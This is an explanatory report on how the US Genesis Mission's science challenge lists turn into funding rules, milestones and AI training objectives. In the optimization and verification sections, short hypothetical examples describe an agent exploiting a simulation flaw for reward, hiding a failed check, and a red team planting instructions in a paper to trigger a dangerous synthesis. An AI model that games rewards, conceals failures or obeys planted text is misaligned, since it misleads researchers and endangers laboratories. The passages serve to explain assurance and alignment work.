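# How Government Challenge Lists Shape What AI-for-Science Systems Optimize

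## What a government challenge list is and how it reaches an AI system

A challenge list is a published set of problems that a government asks researchers to solve, usually with funding attached. Some governments now write such lists for AI-for-science systems, meaning the models, agents and automated laboratories that make predictions, produce designs, prove theorems or run experiments. One such list is for the Genesis Mission, a US effort led by the Department of Energy.

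Each of the 26 entries in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has the same four parts: a problem, a way AI might help, a reason the department suits the work, and an expected national benefit. Some entries include a number. For example, the goal for nuclear power is to at least double the speed of reactor schedules and cut operating costs by more than half. The entry on manufacturing has no number and does not define success.

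A challenge list differs from a prize, a roadmap and a benchmark, though it is easy to confuse with them. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) defines a grand innovation prize as a large sum for the first or best solution to a challenge that the organizers specify beforehand. The organizers therefore have to decide what counts as winning, which can be difficult. Those behind the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, a contest for very fuel-efficient cars, revised their criteria several times. A challenge list doesn't need a rule for winning. A roadmap puts steps in order, often with dates, and the fusion entry on the Genesis list refers readers to a separate fusion roadmap for that. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare two systems.

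### From a listed problem to a training objective

A listed problem reaches an AI system in five steps. Officials choose the problem, an agency issues a call for proposals, reviewers judge the proposals against criteria, the agency and the winning team agree on a milestone or benchmark, and engineers turn that into a training objective or a rule for selecting among models. Different people make the decisions at each step, usually from a less detailed description of the problem than the people before them had.

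One example is the search for a better solid electrolyte, a solid that carries ions between a battery's electrodes in place of the flammable liquid in most current cells.

Senior officials choose the problems on a government challenge list. In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump told the Secretary of Energy to name at least 20 challenges, and told his science adviser to review and expand the list with other agencies. A carmaker might want a battery that is cheap, charges quickly and lasts for years. On the list, that goal falls under "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality", a title that is broad enough to cover fusion reactor walls as well and includes no reference to the carmaker or to how good the battery must be.

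Program offices inside the agency write the call for applications. In the Department of Energy's main call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the materials topic lists batteries among the technologies it should speed up, and one of its focus areas is automated platforms for discovering energy storage materials. The call is for work with AI, so it would not fund a chemist who thinks the quickest route to a better electrolyte is more patient testing of existing ones. The call also leaves out some of the listed problems. Its 21 topics only partly overlap with the 26 challenges, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, noted in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026).

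The agency sets the review criteria, expert reviewers apply them, and a selection official makes the final choice. The official may also consider the department's priorities and the balance among its programs. For fundamental research, reviewers assess how well a proposal achieves "AI advantage", the Genesis Mission's term for a measured gain from adding AI to a research workflow. For applied work, they look for a path to better performance indicators, such as lower cost or improved safety. A battery proposal that spans both kinds of work is judged on both. Reviewers also want a clear and realistic timeline, which is hard to provide for a team that thinks nobody yet knows which chemistry will work. The outcome is a decision to fund or not to fund, whatever doubts the reviewers had.

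The research team has real influence over its milestones. The Department of Energy lets applicants propose their own measures of AI advantage, then holds a go/no-go evaluation six months into a nine-month first award. One of its contract types pays only when the team completes a negotiated milestone. Six months is very short for testing a battery that has to survive years of charging, so a team will probably promise something it can measure sooner, such as fifty candidate materials whose calculated conductivity passes some threshold. Calculated conductivity is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result people want. Pursuing the proxy at the expense of that result is called metric fixation.

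Engineers choose the **objective**, the quantity a system is trained, tuned or selected to improve. *MatOS* (2026), a study from outside the American program, illustrates this stage. The AI Materials Team at Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing used a system of AI agents to screen 30,364,908 candidate structures for solid electrolytes. A model that uses only chemical composition cut these to 5,068,744. A second model's predictions of stability, electronic properties and elastic properties, along with a rule on lithium content, reduced them to 14,596. Limits on electrochemical stability, element availability and mechanical properties left 1,251. Room-temperature simulations of atomic motion then identified 124 structures that might conduct ions quickly, and checks on those simulations left 97.

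A funnel like this is useful because nobody could synthesize thirty million compounds. But the 97 conductivities are calculated, and none of the filters tested a material in a working battery. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists interfaces and reproducibility among the remaining difficulties. A conductivity threshold does not show what happens where the electrolyte touches an electrode, or whether a second laboratory can make the same material.

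The executive order also requires a yearly update of the list and a yearly report on outcomes, including measurable advances, publications and prototypes. Officials who revise the list will therefore mostly see results that earlier decisions made it possible to count.

### How an AI system is optimized

Optimizing an AI system means adjusting it to improve some number. For most scientific prediction models, that number is a loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. If a model predicts that an alloy melts at 310 °C and the reference value is 300 °C, the error is 10 degrees. Training software averages such errors over many examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the average, so a property that does not affect the loss has no direct effect on the settings.

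An average can also hide large errors on rare cases. The best alloy model in *MatOS* had a mean error of 3.18 °C on two- and three-element test alloys. On five-element alloys, of which the training set had only 159, the mean error was 20.61 °C.

Agents often learn instead from a reward, which is a score for an action or a whole attempt. The developers do not have to supply the right answer. An agent that proposes electrolytes might earn a point for every candidate that passes a simulation, and training then makes the choices that earned points more likely. If a flaw in the simulation lets bad candidates pass, the agent can earn points by exploiting it too.

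The last method is selection, which means building or collecting many models, scoring them all, and keeping the best. The Beijing team chose its simulation model this way. The model had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, but the reference values came from other, more specialized simulations. In the sixth comparison, on oxides at room temperature, its mean error was 0.92 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or roughly a factor of eight in how fast lithium moves.

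Selection applies to candidate materials as well as to models, and the same team's search for an alloy shows what can go wrong. The team wanted an alloy that melts near 300 °C over a narrow range. A language model proposed compositions, and a formula scored them. The formula gave a weight of 0.3 each to closeness to 300 °C, a narrow melting range, and a suitable temperature at which melting begins, and a weight of 0.1 to a low fraction of leftover solid. After 286 compositions, the best scored 0.927, and its melting midpoint was within 0.03 °C of the target. It still failed the team's acceptance test because its leftover solid fraction was 0.142 and the limit was 0.1. The 11 compositions that met this limit all began to melt too early. The team could see the failure because it had kept its acceptance criteria separate from the score.

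### Verification, assurance and alignment

That acceptance test is a form of result verification, which means checking that a scientific output, such as a proof, material or forecast, is correct. In the electrolyte search, for example, researchers could make one of the 97 candidates and measure its conductivity.

System assurance is evidence that the AI system behaves reliably. People gather it through testing, auditing, formal proof or red-teaming, which means trying to make the system fail. A red team might plant false instructions in a paper that the battery agent will read, then see whether the agent orders a dangerous synthesis. Measuring the conductivity of a finished electrolyte would not reveal this weakness. Nor does system assurance show that the materials are good, because a reliable agent will return bad ones if the simulation it uses is wrong.

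Alignment research studies how to make a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Suppose the battery agent would earn more reward by hiding a failed check on its best candidate. An assurance team would try to find out whether the agent hides the failure, while an alignment researcher would look for a training method that produces agents that report it anyway. Alignment is one part of AI safety research, which covers all work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or wrong goals.

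Result verification, safeguards and assurance can be a little hard to tell apart. The software in *MatOS* includes "guard" steps that compare intermediate results with scientific conditions, which is result verification even though it happens inside the system. The software also checks any change that an agent proposes to its own research plan, which is a safeguard on the system. Evidence that this safeguard works under pressure would be assurance.

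The words used in a challenge list are a poor guide for counting the topics it covers. In the materials topic of its call, the Department of Energy asks for learning systems that are "interpretable, trustworthy", but none of the topic's focus areas is about how to establish that a system deserves trust. Another entry on the Genesis list has "Ensuring Safety" in its title, but it refers to the safety of the nuclear enterprise.

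### A short history of missions

Challenge lists belong to an older family of policies called mission-oriented programs, which organize public research funding around a stated national goal instead of proposals on topics researchers choose. The OECD's *Tackling Policy Challenges Through Public Sector Innovation* distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, confined to science, technology and innovation policy, from a broad one that includes public sector reform. Lists for AI-for-science fall under the narrow sense.

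The usual models are two American programs, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Apollo at one point employed 500,000 people and involved 20,000 organizations, according to *Mission-oriented innovation*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta. It cost $28 billion, or about $283 billion adjusted for inflation, according to Civil Service World's *Learning from moonshots*.

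DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, dates from 1958. Its ongoing purpose is to develop breakthrough technology for national security, with no single final goal. Its program managers, who serve for limited terms, choose problems and fund a range of risky projects.

President Nixon's war on cancer, which began with the National Cancer Act of 1971, applied the moonshot idea to biology. Nesta judges it "at best, a partial success". Apollo's engineers could rely on settled physics, whereas cancer researchers did not yet understand the disease they had to cure. Foray and colleagues describe a long-running dispute over how to proceed in such cases at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Members of Congress and patient lobbies want money directed at particular diseases, while many leading scientists argue that cures depend on basic knowledge of how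 the body works. The institutes fund both kinds of research, but scientists have traditionally run them and leaned toward basic research.

Missions spread again in the late 2010s, this time to social problems as well as technical ones. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* warns about "mission-washing", the practice of giving existing work a mission label.

President Trump's order compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Foray and colleagues think Manhattan and Apollo are the wrong models for most present problems, and their reasons fit the battery case well. Each project sought one technical capability and ended once it succeeded. The government paid for all the research and was also the customer. A new electrolyte will be used only if private manufacturers choose it over the one they already buy, and it will need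 years of improvement after the first success.

### The case for and against naming problems centrally

The argument in favour is mostly about direction and coordination. Mazzucato (2018), in *Mission-oriented innovation policies*, argues that innovation has a direction as well as a speed, and that governments should choose the direction openly. A shared goal helps coordinate people who would otherwise plan separately. Going to the Moon, for example, took advances in textiles and nutrition as well as rocketry. A well-defined goal also allows intermediate targets, so outsiders can check progress. It may attract private money too, because firms invest where they expect growth. Economists call it crowding in when public support increases private work, or when new support for one problem increases work on another. Crowding out is when such support reduces other work, as when money for electrolytes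 draws chemists away from battery recycling.

Unplanned benefits, such as Apollo's push toward compact computers, don't help in deciding which mission to choose if nobody could have predicted them. Supporters often cite such benefits as a further argument, but this makes the argument weaker than it looks.

The classic objection comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. The helpers work fastest when each can see the whole table and respond to every piece the others fit. Scientists do the same by reading one another's results, so the person best placed to judge each step takes it. If one authority directed the helpers, the group would be only as effective as that one person. Polanyi called the aim of steering science toward public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical"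 and predicted that central direction would bring science nearly to a standstill.

Polanyi's forecast was too strong. Foray and colleagues point out that the US Defense Department has been the principal supporter of scientific research in a significant number of fields since 1945, and those fields did not stop. The puzzle analogy also assumes that it does not matter which corner is finished first, but the order matters a great deal to a government facing an energy shortage. Polanyi's argument still has force on method. A list that asks for better batteries leaves chemists free to use what they know, whereas a call that prescribes the tool, the timetable and the measure of success overrides much of that local knowledge, and the Genesis call prescribes the tool.

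Foray and colleagues favor having a central body set broad priorities and evaluate results, while many separate groups decide how to do the work. Mazzucato also wants bottom-up experimentation within missions, and a portfolio of projects in which some will fail. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds, and much of it is about how much detail the central body should dictate.

When a government sets research priorities centrally, the choice is partly political. Foray and colleagues cite American agricultural research as an example of how powerful users can capture a public program, and they warn that established firms tend to push research toward small, near-term improvements. Shortening a list is hard for similar reasons. IFP wants fewer than 26 priorities for the Genesis Mission, arguing that the Manhattan Project had only one, but it expects friction inside the department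 and resistance from members of Congress whose states or districts would lose out.

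## How the United States chose the 26 Genesis Mission challenges

Executive Order 14363, which President Trump signed on November 24, 2025, created the Genesis Mission and gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to submit at least 20 challenges. The order, published in the Federal Register, required the list to span priority domains including nuclear fission and fusion energy, quantum information science, biotechnology, critical materials, advanced manufacturing, and computer chips and other microelectronics. Each challenge had to be nationally important, and the Secretary had to judge that the mission could address it. The order sets no other test, and its section on the challenges does not provide for public comment or outside scientific review.

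Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then had 30 days to review the list and coordinate a longer one with other agencies, which could propose their own problems. Agencies in the mission must use its shared computing platform for research that fits the longer list, as far as their budgets and the law allow. The Secretary revises the list every year to reflect progress, emerging national needs and the administration's research priorities, so he can drop a challenge because those priorities have changed, even if no one has solved it.

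The department's yearly report to the President covers six subjects: the state of the platform, the linking of laboratories, users and training, research results, partnerships with companies, and any new powers the department needs. The order does not require the department to report on each challenge or to compare results with targets. A report that listed new users, new partners and many publications would look good even if reactors had become no cheaper to run.

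### From the order to the list

The Department of Energy's public account of how it chose the challenges is short. According to its February 12, 2026 press release, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, the department picked each challenge for its potential to bring measurable benefits to Americans and to speed up progress through the mission's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships.

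Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, had been more specific the week before, during a visit to Brookhaven National Laboratory. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that Gil said a suitable problem probably has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model's performance improves as the model grows and trains on more data. Gil added that some problems lack the data and others need AI methods that do not exist yet. Brookhaven researchers showed him a model for nuclear and particle physics that used 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's collider, and he said their results matched the scaling laws the department was looking for.

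Gil's test is a sensible guide to where extra computing power will help. But it doesn't measure how much a problem matters, and a problem can pass it only after someone has collected a lot of data.

In December 2025, before the list existed, the department also announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at its own national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

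### What is on the list

The 26 challenges fall roughly into four groups, though a few could sit in more than one.

Six of the challenges concern energy: nuclear reactors, fusion, the cleanup of old nuclear sites, water forecasting, the electric grid, and underground oil, gas and heat. The cleanup is an estimated $540 billion liability over eight decades and involves about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in tanks. Six more are in discovery science: quantum algorithms, quantum devices, autonomous laboratories, materials design, particle accelerators, and an attempt to train AI on results from across physics at once. The six industrial challenges are manufacturing, buildings, biotechnology, critical minerals, microelectronics and data centers.

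Nuclear security is the largest group, with eight entries, all assigned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The entries include scientific work, such as tracing nuclear material to its source, and tasks closer to administration, such as digitizing eighty years of paper records or drafting safety documents faster. IFP, the think tank that wants a shorter list, describes the mission as an effort to bring AI into every part of the department, including permitting and other bureaucratic functions.

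Judging by their titles, only eight of the 26 challenges match any of the six domains in the executive order, and none of those eight is in nuclear security. The order allowed challenges outside those domains because it introduced its list with the word "including". The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the department was describing its own work.

### How the template favors what the department already has

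The water entry is a typical example of the four-part template. The challenge is that gaps in the science of land and atmosphere limit forecasts of water supply weeks to years ahead. The AI solution is models of clouds, water flows and the wider water cycle, which would need a fraction of the computing power that existing models use. As justification, the Department of Energy describes itself as the only agency with the necessary AI expertise, computing power and integrated models. The national impact is better forecasts of water supply as energy production expands.

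The template influences the choice of challenges most through the justification. Nearly every entry's justification cites data, computers or facilities that the department already has. The nuclear power entry names seven test and computing facilities at three laboratories, along with decades of operating data. The cleanup entry cites more than 30 years of records from plants that process nuclear waste. Microelectronics is the clearest exception, because its justification is based on the department's long experience in the field. The grid entry is a partial exception, because utilities hold the critical data, while the department offers test sites and good relations with grid operators.

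Choosing problems this way is practical, because a team that already has the data and instruments can start at once, and the Secretary had only 60 days to produce the list. But even an important problem will have a weak justification if nobody has built the instrument for it yet. The template also has no place for a budget or a comparison with problems the department left off. Its second part is always an AI solution, so it leaves no room for the possibility that AI is the wrong tool.

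In a few entries, improving AI is part of the purpose. The department wants to predict the chaotic behavior of particle beams partly because doing so "could push AI to develop new capabilities". It also wants to model underground reservoirs, which nobody can observe directly, partly because AI that learned to reason about them would be useful wherever scientists have only indirect evidence. These problems would be attractive for training AI even if solving them had modest direct benefits.

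### The stated targets

The mission's overall goal is to make American science and engineering twice as productive within ten years, and to double their impact. The order does not contain this goal, and officials have worded it differently. Kratsios spoke in February of doubling the pace of discovery, while the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) refers to doubling research output. The wording matters because a laboratory that published twice as many papers with twice as many staff would have doubled its output without becoming more productive.

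Targets for single challenges are scarce. Three entries on the February list have exact figures and six more indicate a rough size of improvement.

| Challenge | Stated target | What would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Schedules at least twice as fast | Speed |
| Nuclear energy | Operating costs down by more than 50% | Cost |
| Electric grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster | Speed |
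| Electric grid | Electricity cost at least 10% better | Cost |
| Electric grid | Reliability at least 10% better | Quality |
| Streamlining nuclear production | Planning and documentation time down by over 50% | Speed |
| Biotechnology | Industrial production faster by orders of magnitude | Speed |
| Materials for nuclear deterrence | New plutonium purification methods in days, not months | Speed |
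| Materials design | Time to market cut from years or decades to months or a few years | Speed |
| Unifying physics | Analysis faster by orders of magnitude | Speed |
| Nuclear threat response | Detection to response in hours, not days | Speed |
| Historic nuclear data | Manual cataloging effort down by an order of magnitude | Cost (labor) |

Of the 26 challenges, 23 have no exact figure, and 17 have no figure at all, only phrases such as "a fraction of the traditional time and cost". Of the twelve targets in the table, eight concern speed, three concern cost or labor, and one concerns quality, specifically the reliability of the power supply. Several entries mention greater accuracy or fewer false alarms, but none gives a number for either.

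Even the exact figures are hard to check. None of the three entries has a deadline or a baseline, so it's unclear which reactor project new ones should be twice as fast as. The grid target is at least a 10% improvement in cost and reliability on the list, but up to 10% in the press release issued with it.

The nuclear target has since become more specific. The Department of Energy's current challenges page describes Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to make design and licensing work ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster. The department expects the project to help industry halve deployment times and operating costs.

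Whether it could halve them depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a reactor takes ten years: two for design and licensing, one for manufacturing and seven for construction, one after another. If Prometheus met both targets, the total would fall to about seven and a half years. If the ten years were instead split into four for design and licensing, two for manufacturing and four for construction, the total would fall to about five. The project could therefore succeed by its own measures and still fall far short of the national target. But its measures are easier to test, and the team has more control over them.

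### The Institute for Progress critique

IFP supports the mission but has three main complaints about the list. One is that the challenges largely come from research already under way at the department's 17 national laboratories. For example, the nuclear entry builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work with digital twins (computer models that copy a real process), and the grid entry builds on simulations at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado.

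The department's own examples support this. Its challenges page presents MALA, software from Sandia National Laboratories and a partner institute, as work toward the materials challenge. MALA predicts how electrons behave in a material, and for systems of 2,000 atoms it has run more than 5,000 times faster than the standard method. The software is a real advance, but it won an industry award in 2023, two years before the mission began. Counting it as progress on the challenge comes close to the mission-washing that the OECD warns about, though the department does give the award date and call MALA an "established capability". The department plans to put the software on the mission's platform so that more people can use it, which would be a new benefit, but a smaller one than the original advance.

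IFP also thinks that 26 challenges are too many, partly because AI research is expensive. It cites Janelia, a nonprofit research campus with a budget of about $100 million a year, which is turning entirely to using AI to understand the brain of one tiny, transparent fish. The department's main call offered $294 million for 21 topics, or about $14 million each if split evenly. The challenges also compete with the platform for attention. A cleanup model needs a particular supercomputer at Argonne and data from Savannah River, whereas a general platform needs data and machines from many laboratories to work together. IFP wants the department to decide whether the challenges or the platform comes first. If the department cuts the list, IFP would favor keeping basic science, classified research and problems of national coordination such as the grid, where the government can do things that companies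 can't.

Finally, IFP complains that too few challenges have measurable outcomes. It wants to know how much the department intends to cut electricity bills or cleanup costs, and how any new materials would change ordinary people's lives. For secret work, it suggests outcomes that officials could report to Congress in classified briefings. It acknowledges that some challenges already include such goals, though often buried in the text.

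Of the three complaints, this one is the most persuasive for applied problems. The department could set a cost target for cleanup without dropping any challenges. The complaint is less persuasive for the physics entry, whose questions include the nature of dark matter. Officials can measure how fast an AI system analyzes collisions, but that speed might have little to do with whether anyone learns what dark matter is.

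### The case for a broad list

One argument for breadth is that nobody knows where AI will help most. IFP itself expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others, because some still lack the data or instruments that AI needs. Starting with small projects in many fields is a reasonable way to find out, if the department later drops the ones that fail.

The challenges can also share tools. Los Alamos National Laboratory built a set of AI agents called URSA that plan research, run code, search the scientific literature and refine hypotheses. The department lists it under the materials design, autonomous laboratories and manufacturing challenges. If many tools can be shared this way, the 26 challenges will cost much less than 26 separate programs.

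Gil has drawn a related lesson from the project that built the first American exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. He considers the project successful but thinks it centered too much on the department's computing office and paid too little attention to uses in physics, chemistry and biology. A broad list of challenges involves those fields from the start.

The political case is at least as strong. The Office of Science oversees ten of the 17 laboratories, the NNSA oversees three, and four other offices oversee one each. The mission depends on all 17 laboratories for data, machines and staff, and a laboratory with no challenge of its own would have little reason to cooperate. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of Department of Energy slides from March 2026, presents coordination across all the laboratories as one of the mission's achievements.

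Gil thinks the mission will last only if Congress appropriates more money for research and passes a bipartisan law to establish it, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Most of the early money came from the department's regular budget. A list with something for every laboratory gives more members of Congress a reason to help, but by early July 2026 the mission had not secured the largest sum at stake, the $1.2 billion the administration had requested for a new office to support it. A House subcommittee left that money out of its spending bill.

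As a compromise, IFP proposes choosing fewer directions, letting every laboratory compete for them, and continuing existing grants in the meantime. Laboratories would keep their current work but lose a guaranteed place on the list. This seems workable, although some members of Congress would still have to accept a competition that their local laboratory might lose.

### The list since July 2026

On July 22, 2026, the White House expanded the list to include challenges from more than 15 agencies and announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Under the executive order's timetable, Kratsios's review should have ended by late February. NASA, one of the new participants, says the White House science office leads the mission, though the Department of Energy still builds the shared platform.

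The expanded list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission: National Science & Technology Challenges*, has 33 entries under five themes: health, industry, infrastructure and energy, discovery, and protection from threats. Twenty-two of the original challenges remain, some with new titles or a wider scope. The buildings entry, for example, now also covers roads, bridges, ports and runways. One broad entry on nuclear deterrence replaces four from February, including those on historic records and safety paperwork.

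Ten entries are new. Four concern health: chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer and veterans' care. The others cover predicting living systems, NASA's data archives, space operations, biological threats, weapon design, and tools for working out what existing software does.

Agencies mostly justified the additions by the assets they could contribute, as the Department of Energy had in February. NASA contributes more than 150 petabytes of data. The Department of Veterans Affairs contributes health records and one of the world's largest genetic datasets, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory already holds copies of these through a partnership that began in 2016. The case for expansion is stronger for the chronic disease entry, because it would combine health records with the Environmental Protection Agency's data on chemicals, which no agency could do alone. The entry's justification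 is also openly political. It attributes the problem's top priority to the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which declared childhood chronic disease a national emergency.

The list of 33 challenges leaves the nuclear power and grid targets unchanged but drops three of the twelve February targets: the cut in planning time, the cut in cataloging effort, and the promise of much faster biotechnology production. The drug discovery entry adds an exact target, to halve within ten years the time it takes to bring a new therapy to patients, and so double the number of new treatments. It is the only exact target on either list with a deadline. Weapon designers have a looser goal, to shorten development from years to months. Not counting an expert forecast in the software entry, three of the 33 challenges have exact targets, the same number as in February.

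The total of 33 is not quite settled. The White House announcement included a challenge for the Department of the Interior on minerals, water, underground energy and biological resources that is not among the 33. The Department of Agriculture plans to launch another on farming, according to Science Societies, a group of American crop and soil science associations.

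## How a listed challenge becomes a funding rule and then a training objective

Inclusion on the Genesis list does not come with funding. The main source of funding for 17 of the 26 original challenges was a single call for applications, which the Department of Energy issued on March 17, 2026, with an expected budget of $293.76 million. The call's rules on who can apply, what applicants should measure and how soon affect the design of an AI system more directly than the list does.

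### From 26 challenges to 99 focus areas

Seventeen of the call's 21 topics match challenges on the February list. The other four cover needs that many fields share: writing and translating code for supercomputers, AI for scientific reasoning, cybersecurity for AI-driven research, and fluid flow in energy equipment.

Nine challenges have no topic in the call. Eight are the nuclear security challenges, which the NNSA planned to handle through a separate mechanism, according to slides from a Department of Energy webinar. The ninth, buildings, is the only civilian challenge left out. It stayed on the list and its scope widened in July, so a challenge can become officially more important without getting a share of the main funding.

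Applicants have to address one of the focus areas listed under each topic, of which there were 99 in March. Each focus area belongs to one or more of the department's program offices, so whether it stays in the call depends partly on their budgets. In April the department removed two offices from parts of the call because they had no money in it, which eliminated one materials focus area. The department also closed 12 others to large awards for the year.

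The grid challenge becomes narrower in the funding call. The challenge on the list is to supply reliable, affordable power as demand grows. The call limits this to three focus areas: models for planners, decision tools for operators, and research on uncertainty in grid models. A project to develop a better electrical transformer would not fit any of them. The topic's introduction keeps the list's targets for speed, cost and reliability, but none of the focus areas includes a number for any of these targets.

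Some focus areas are already close to a training objective. A fusion plant has to make its own tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that it burns as fuel. One focus area includes models that "maximize the tritium breeding ratio", the number of tritium atoms made for each one burned. An engineer could give that goal to an optimizer almost as written. But the part of the plant that makes tritium also has to survive heat and radiation at a reasonable cost, so a team that optimized only the ratio could end up with a design nobody would build. The fusion topic covers structural materials under a different focus area, and a small project may address only one focus area.

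### Two phases and an early decision

Phase I awards pay a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to build a research workflow that uses AI and to measure whether the AI helps. Phase II awards pay a larger team for three years, at three to five times the yearly rate, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). Phase I works out at about $667,000 to $1 million a year, which puts Phase II at about $2 million to $5 million a year. A Phase II award should therefore total roughly $6 million to $15 million, though neither end is a strict limit.

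A team that passes the go/no-go decision at six months may compete for a Phase II award. The department expects to choose only a small fraction of Phase I teams, and the other projects will end. A team therefore has to show some benefit from AI and also look more promising than most of the others that passed.

The department told applicants to budget from July 1, 2026, announced its selections on July 22, and set December 17 as the deadline for follow-on applications. That left teams less than five months between learning of an award and applying for the next one, although the department said in March that the deadline might move. They can also ask to delay the go/no-go review by up to three months, for example to finish an experiment.

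Some teams skipped the six-month decision because applicants who believed they had already met the Phase I goals could apply directly for Phase II. This favored groups that had AI results before the call came out.

### What counts as AI advantage

The call centers on "AI advantage" but doesn't define the term in its ten-page glossary. The Department of Energy instead gives examples of what would count, which are better predictions, closer links between data and experiments, faster discovery, faster experiments, or evidence that performance improves with more data or computing power. Stanford's research office described AI advantage to its researchers as "capabilities, efficiencies, or insights beyond conventional approaches", which is broad enough to cover almost any useful result.

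The performance goal for Phase I is similarly loose. At the six-month review, a team should show progress toward demonstrating AI advantage.

Applicants propose the measures by which their own projects will be judged. A Phase I proposal has five pages of technical content, and the department suggests using about half a page for "Decision Gate Metrics", the measures it can use in the go/no-go decision. It prefers numerical measures, and its one example is scaling behavior, the same property that Gil looked for when choosing the challenges. Letting teams choose makes sense because no single measure would suit both dark matter and cement, but it also lets a cautious team pick a target it already knows it can reach.

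The department gives more guidance for a few focus areas. For scaling up production of biofuels and other bioproducts, it suggests more than a dozen possible measures, including prediction accuracy, product yield, variation between batches, downtime and cost. A team could easily choose a set from that list that covers quality as well as speed.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. The similar term "quantum advantage", which also appears in the call, is measured against what ordinary computers can do, but AI advantage has no common baseline. Applicants must explain why AI is more promising than other solutions. Reviewers compare applied projects with the current state of the art, while the review questions for fundamental research don't specify a comparison.

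Suppose a laboratory's old simulation takes ten hours and a new AI model gives the answer in six minutes, 100 times faster. If a programmer could rewrite the old simulation to run in 30 minutes on modern chips, the AI would be only five times faster than the best alternative. Both figures are true, but a team that needs to impress reviewers will probably report the first.

A six-month test favors gains that can be shown quickly, and speed is usually the quickest to show. A team can time a program in an afternoon, but evidence about rare failures takes much longer to gather. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than one dangerous case in 1,000, a team needs to test it on about 3,000 dangerous cases and find no misses. (A tool with a miss rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 0.999ⁿ probability of missing none of *n* cases, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000.) Simulated cases can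 be quick to generate, so a grid team might manage this in days, but no team can collect 3,000 real blackouts in six months.

The bias is weaker than the timetable suggests, because the department wants to know whether a project is on a path to a major new capability, which it doesn't have to reach within six months. A materials team could point to calculated properties that improve with every round of experiments. But this works best for qualities that improve steadily and have a good early indicator, and a material's lifetime often meets neither condition.

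### How reviewers choose

Reviewers use five criteria, which the Department of Energy ranks by importance. Merit and impact come first, followed by technical approach, team and resources, commercial potential (for applied projects only) and budget. The first criterion includes the question about AI advantage and, for applied projects, the question about performance indicators.

The department lists cost reduction, improved safety and enhanced efficiency as examples of performance indicators. Because these are only examples, an applicant could answer the question well by cutting costs and leaving safety as it was. The general criteria also set no minimum level of safety for cheaper technologies, though some topics add their own conditions, such as the nuclear topic's conditions on verification and human oversight.

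Safety also tends to get vaguer targets than speed. For fluid flow, the department wants to make the design of energy technologies 5 to 10 times faster and cut operating inefficiencies by 15% to 25%, but it wants safety and reliability to improve "significantly". A team that has to report numbers after six months will find it much easier to report progress on the first two goals.

Under technical approach, reviewers of applied projects consider whether the tests represent realistic operating conditions and whether the project accounts for safety and environmental effects. A careful reviewer therefore has good reason to ask for an error rate under stress as well as an average speed. Reviewers of fundamental research are not asked about realistic conditions, although they do judge whether the experiments and models are robust.

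Other rules narrow the field before or after review. An institution may lead only one application per focus area, so a university with three good ideas for the same area has to drop two or let partners elsewhere lead them. In April the department added the availability of computing resources to the factors the selection official may consider. It expects demand for its computers to exceed supply, and it allocates time on them separately after making the awards, so a funded team may still have to wait for the computer it needs to train its model.

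### The awards

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards, 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by nonprofits. The selected teams were only invited to negotiate, and the department could still withdraw. On October 8 the department added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I awards, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). It puts the first-year total at 297, one more than the sum of the two announcements.

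Everglade, a consultancy, reports that more than 800 institutions submitted over 5,000 applications. If so, fewer than 6% of applications succeeded in July. The share of projects that succeeded was probably higher, because partners on one project could each file an application.

The July announcement does not give the number of projects in each topic. The large awards are easier to sort, and the table lists ten of them, each under the topic that fits best.

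| Topic | Lead institution | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Idaho National Laboratory | Halve reactor development times and operating costs |
| Fusion | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Simulate and optimize the operation of a demonstration device |
| Biotechnology | University of California San Diego | Expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models |
| Biotechnology | University of Washington | Predict and design working enzymes |
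| Critical minerals | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Extract rare-earth elements more efficiently |
| Microelectronics | Fermilab | Rapidly design chips for extreme conditions |
| Particle accelerators | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Run and design accelerators faster and more efficiently |
| Unifying physics | MIT | Speed up discoveries about fundamental particles |
| Quantum algorithms | Harvard University | Design error correction to suit scientific uses |
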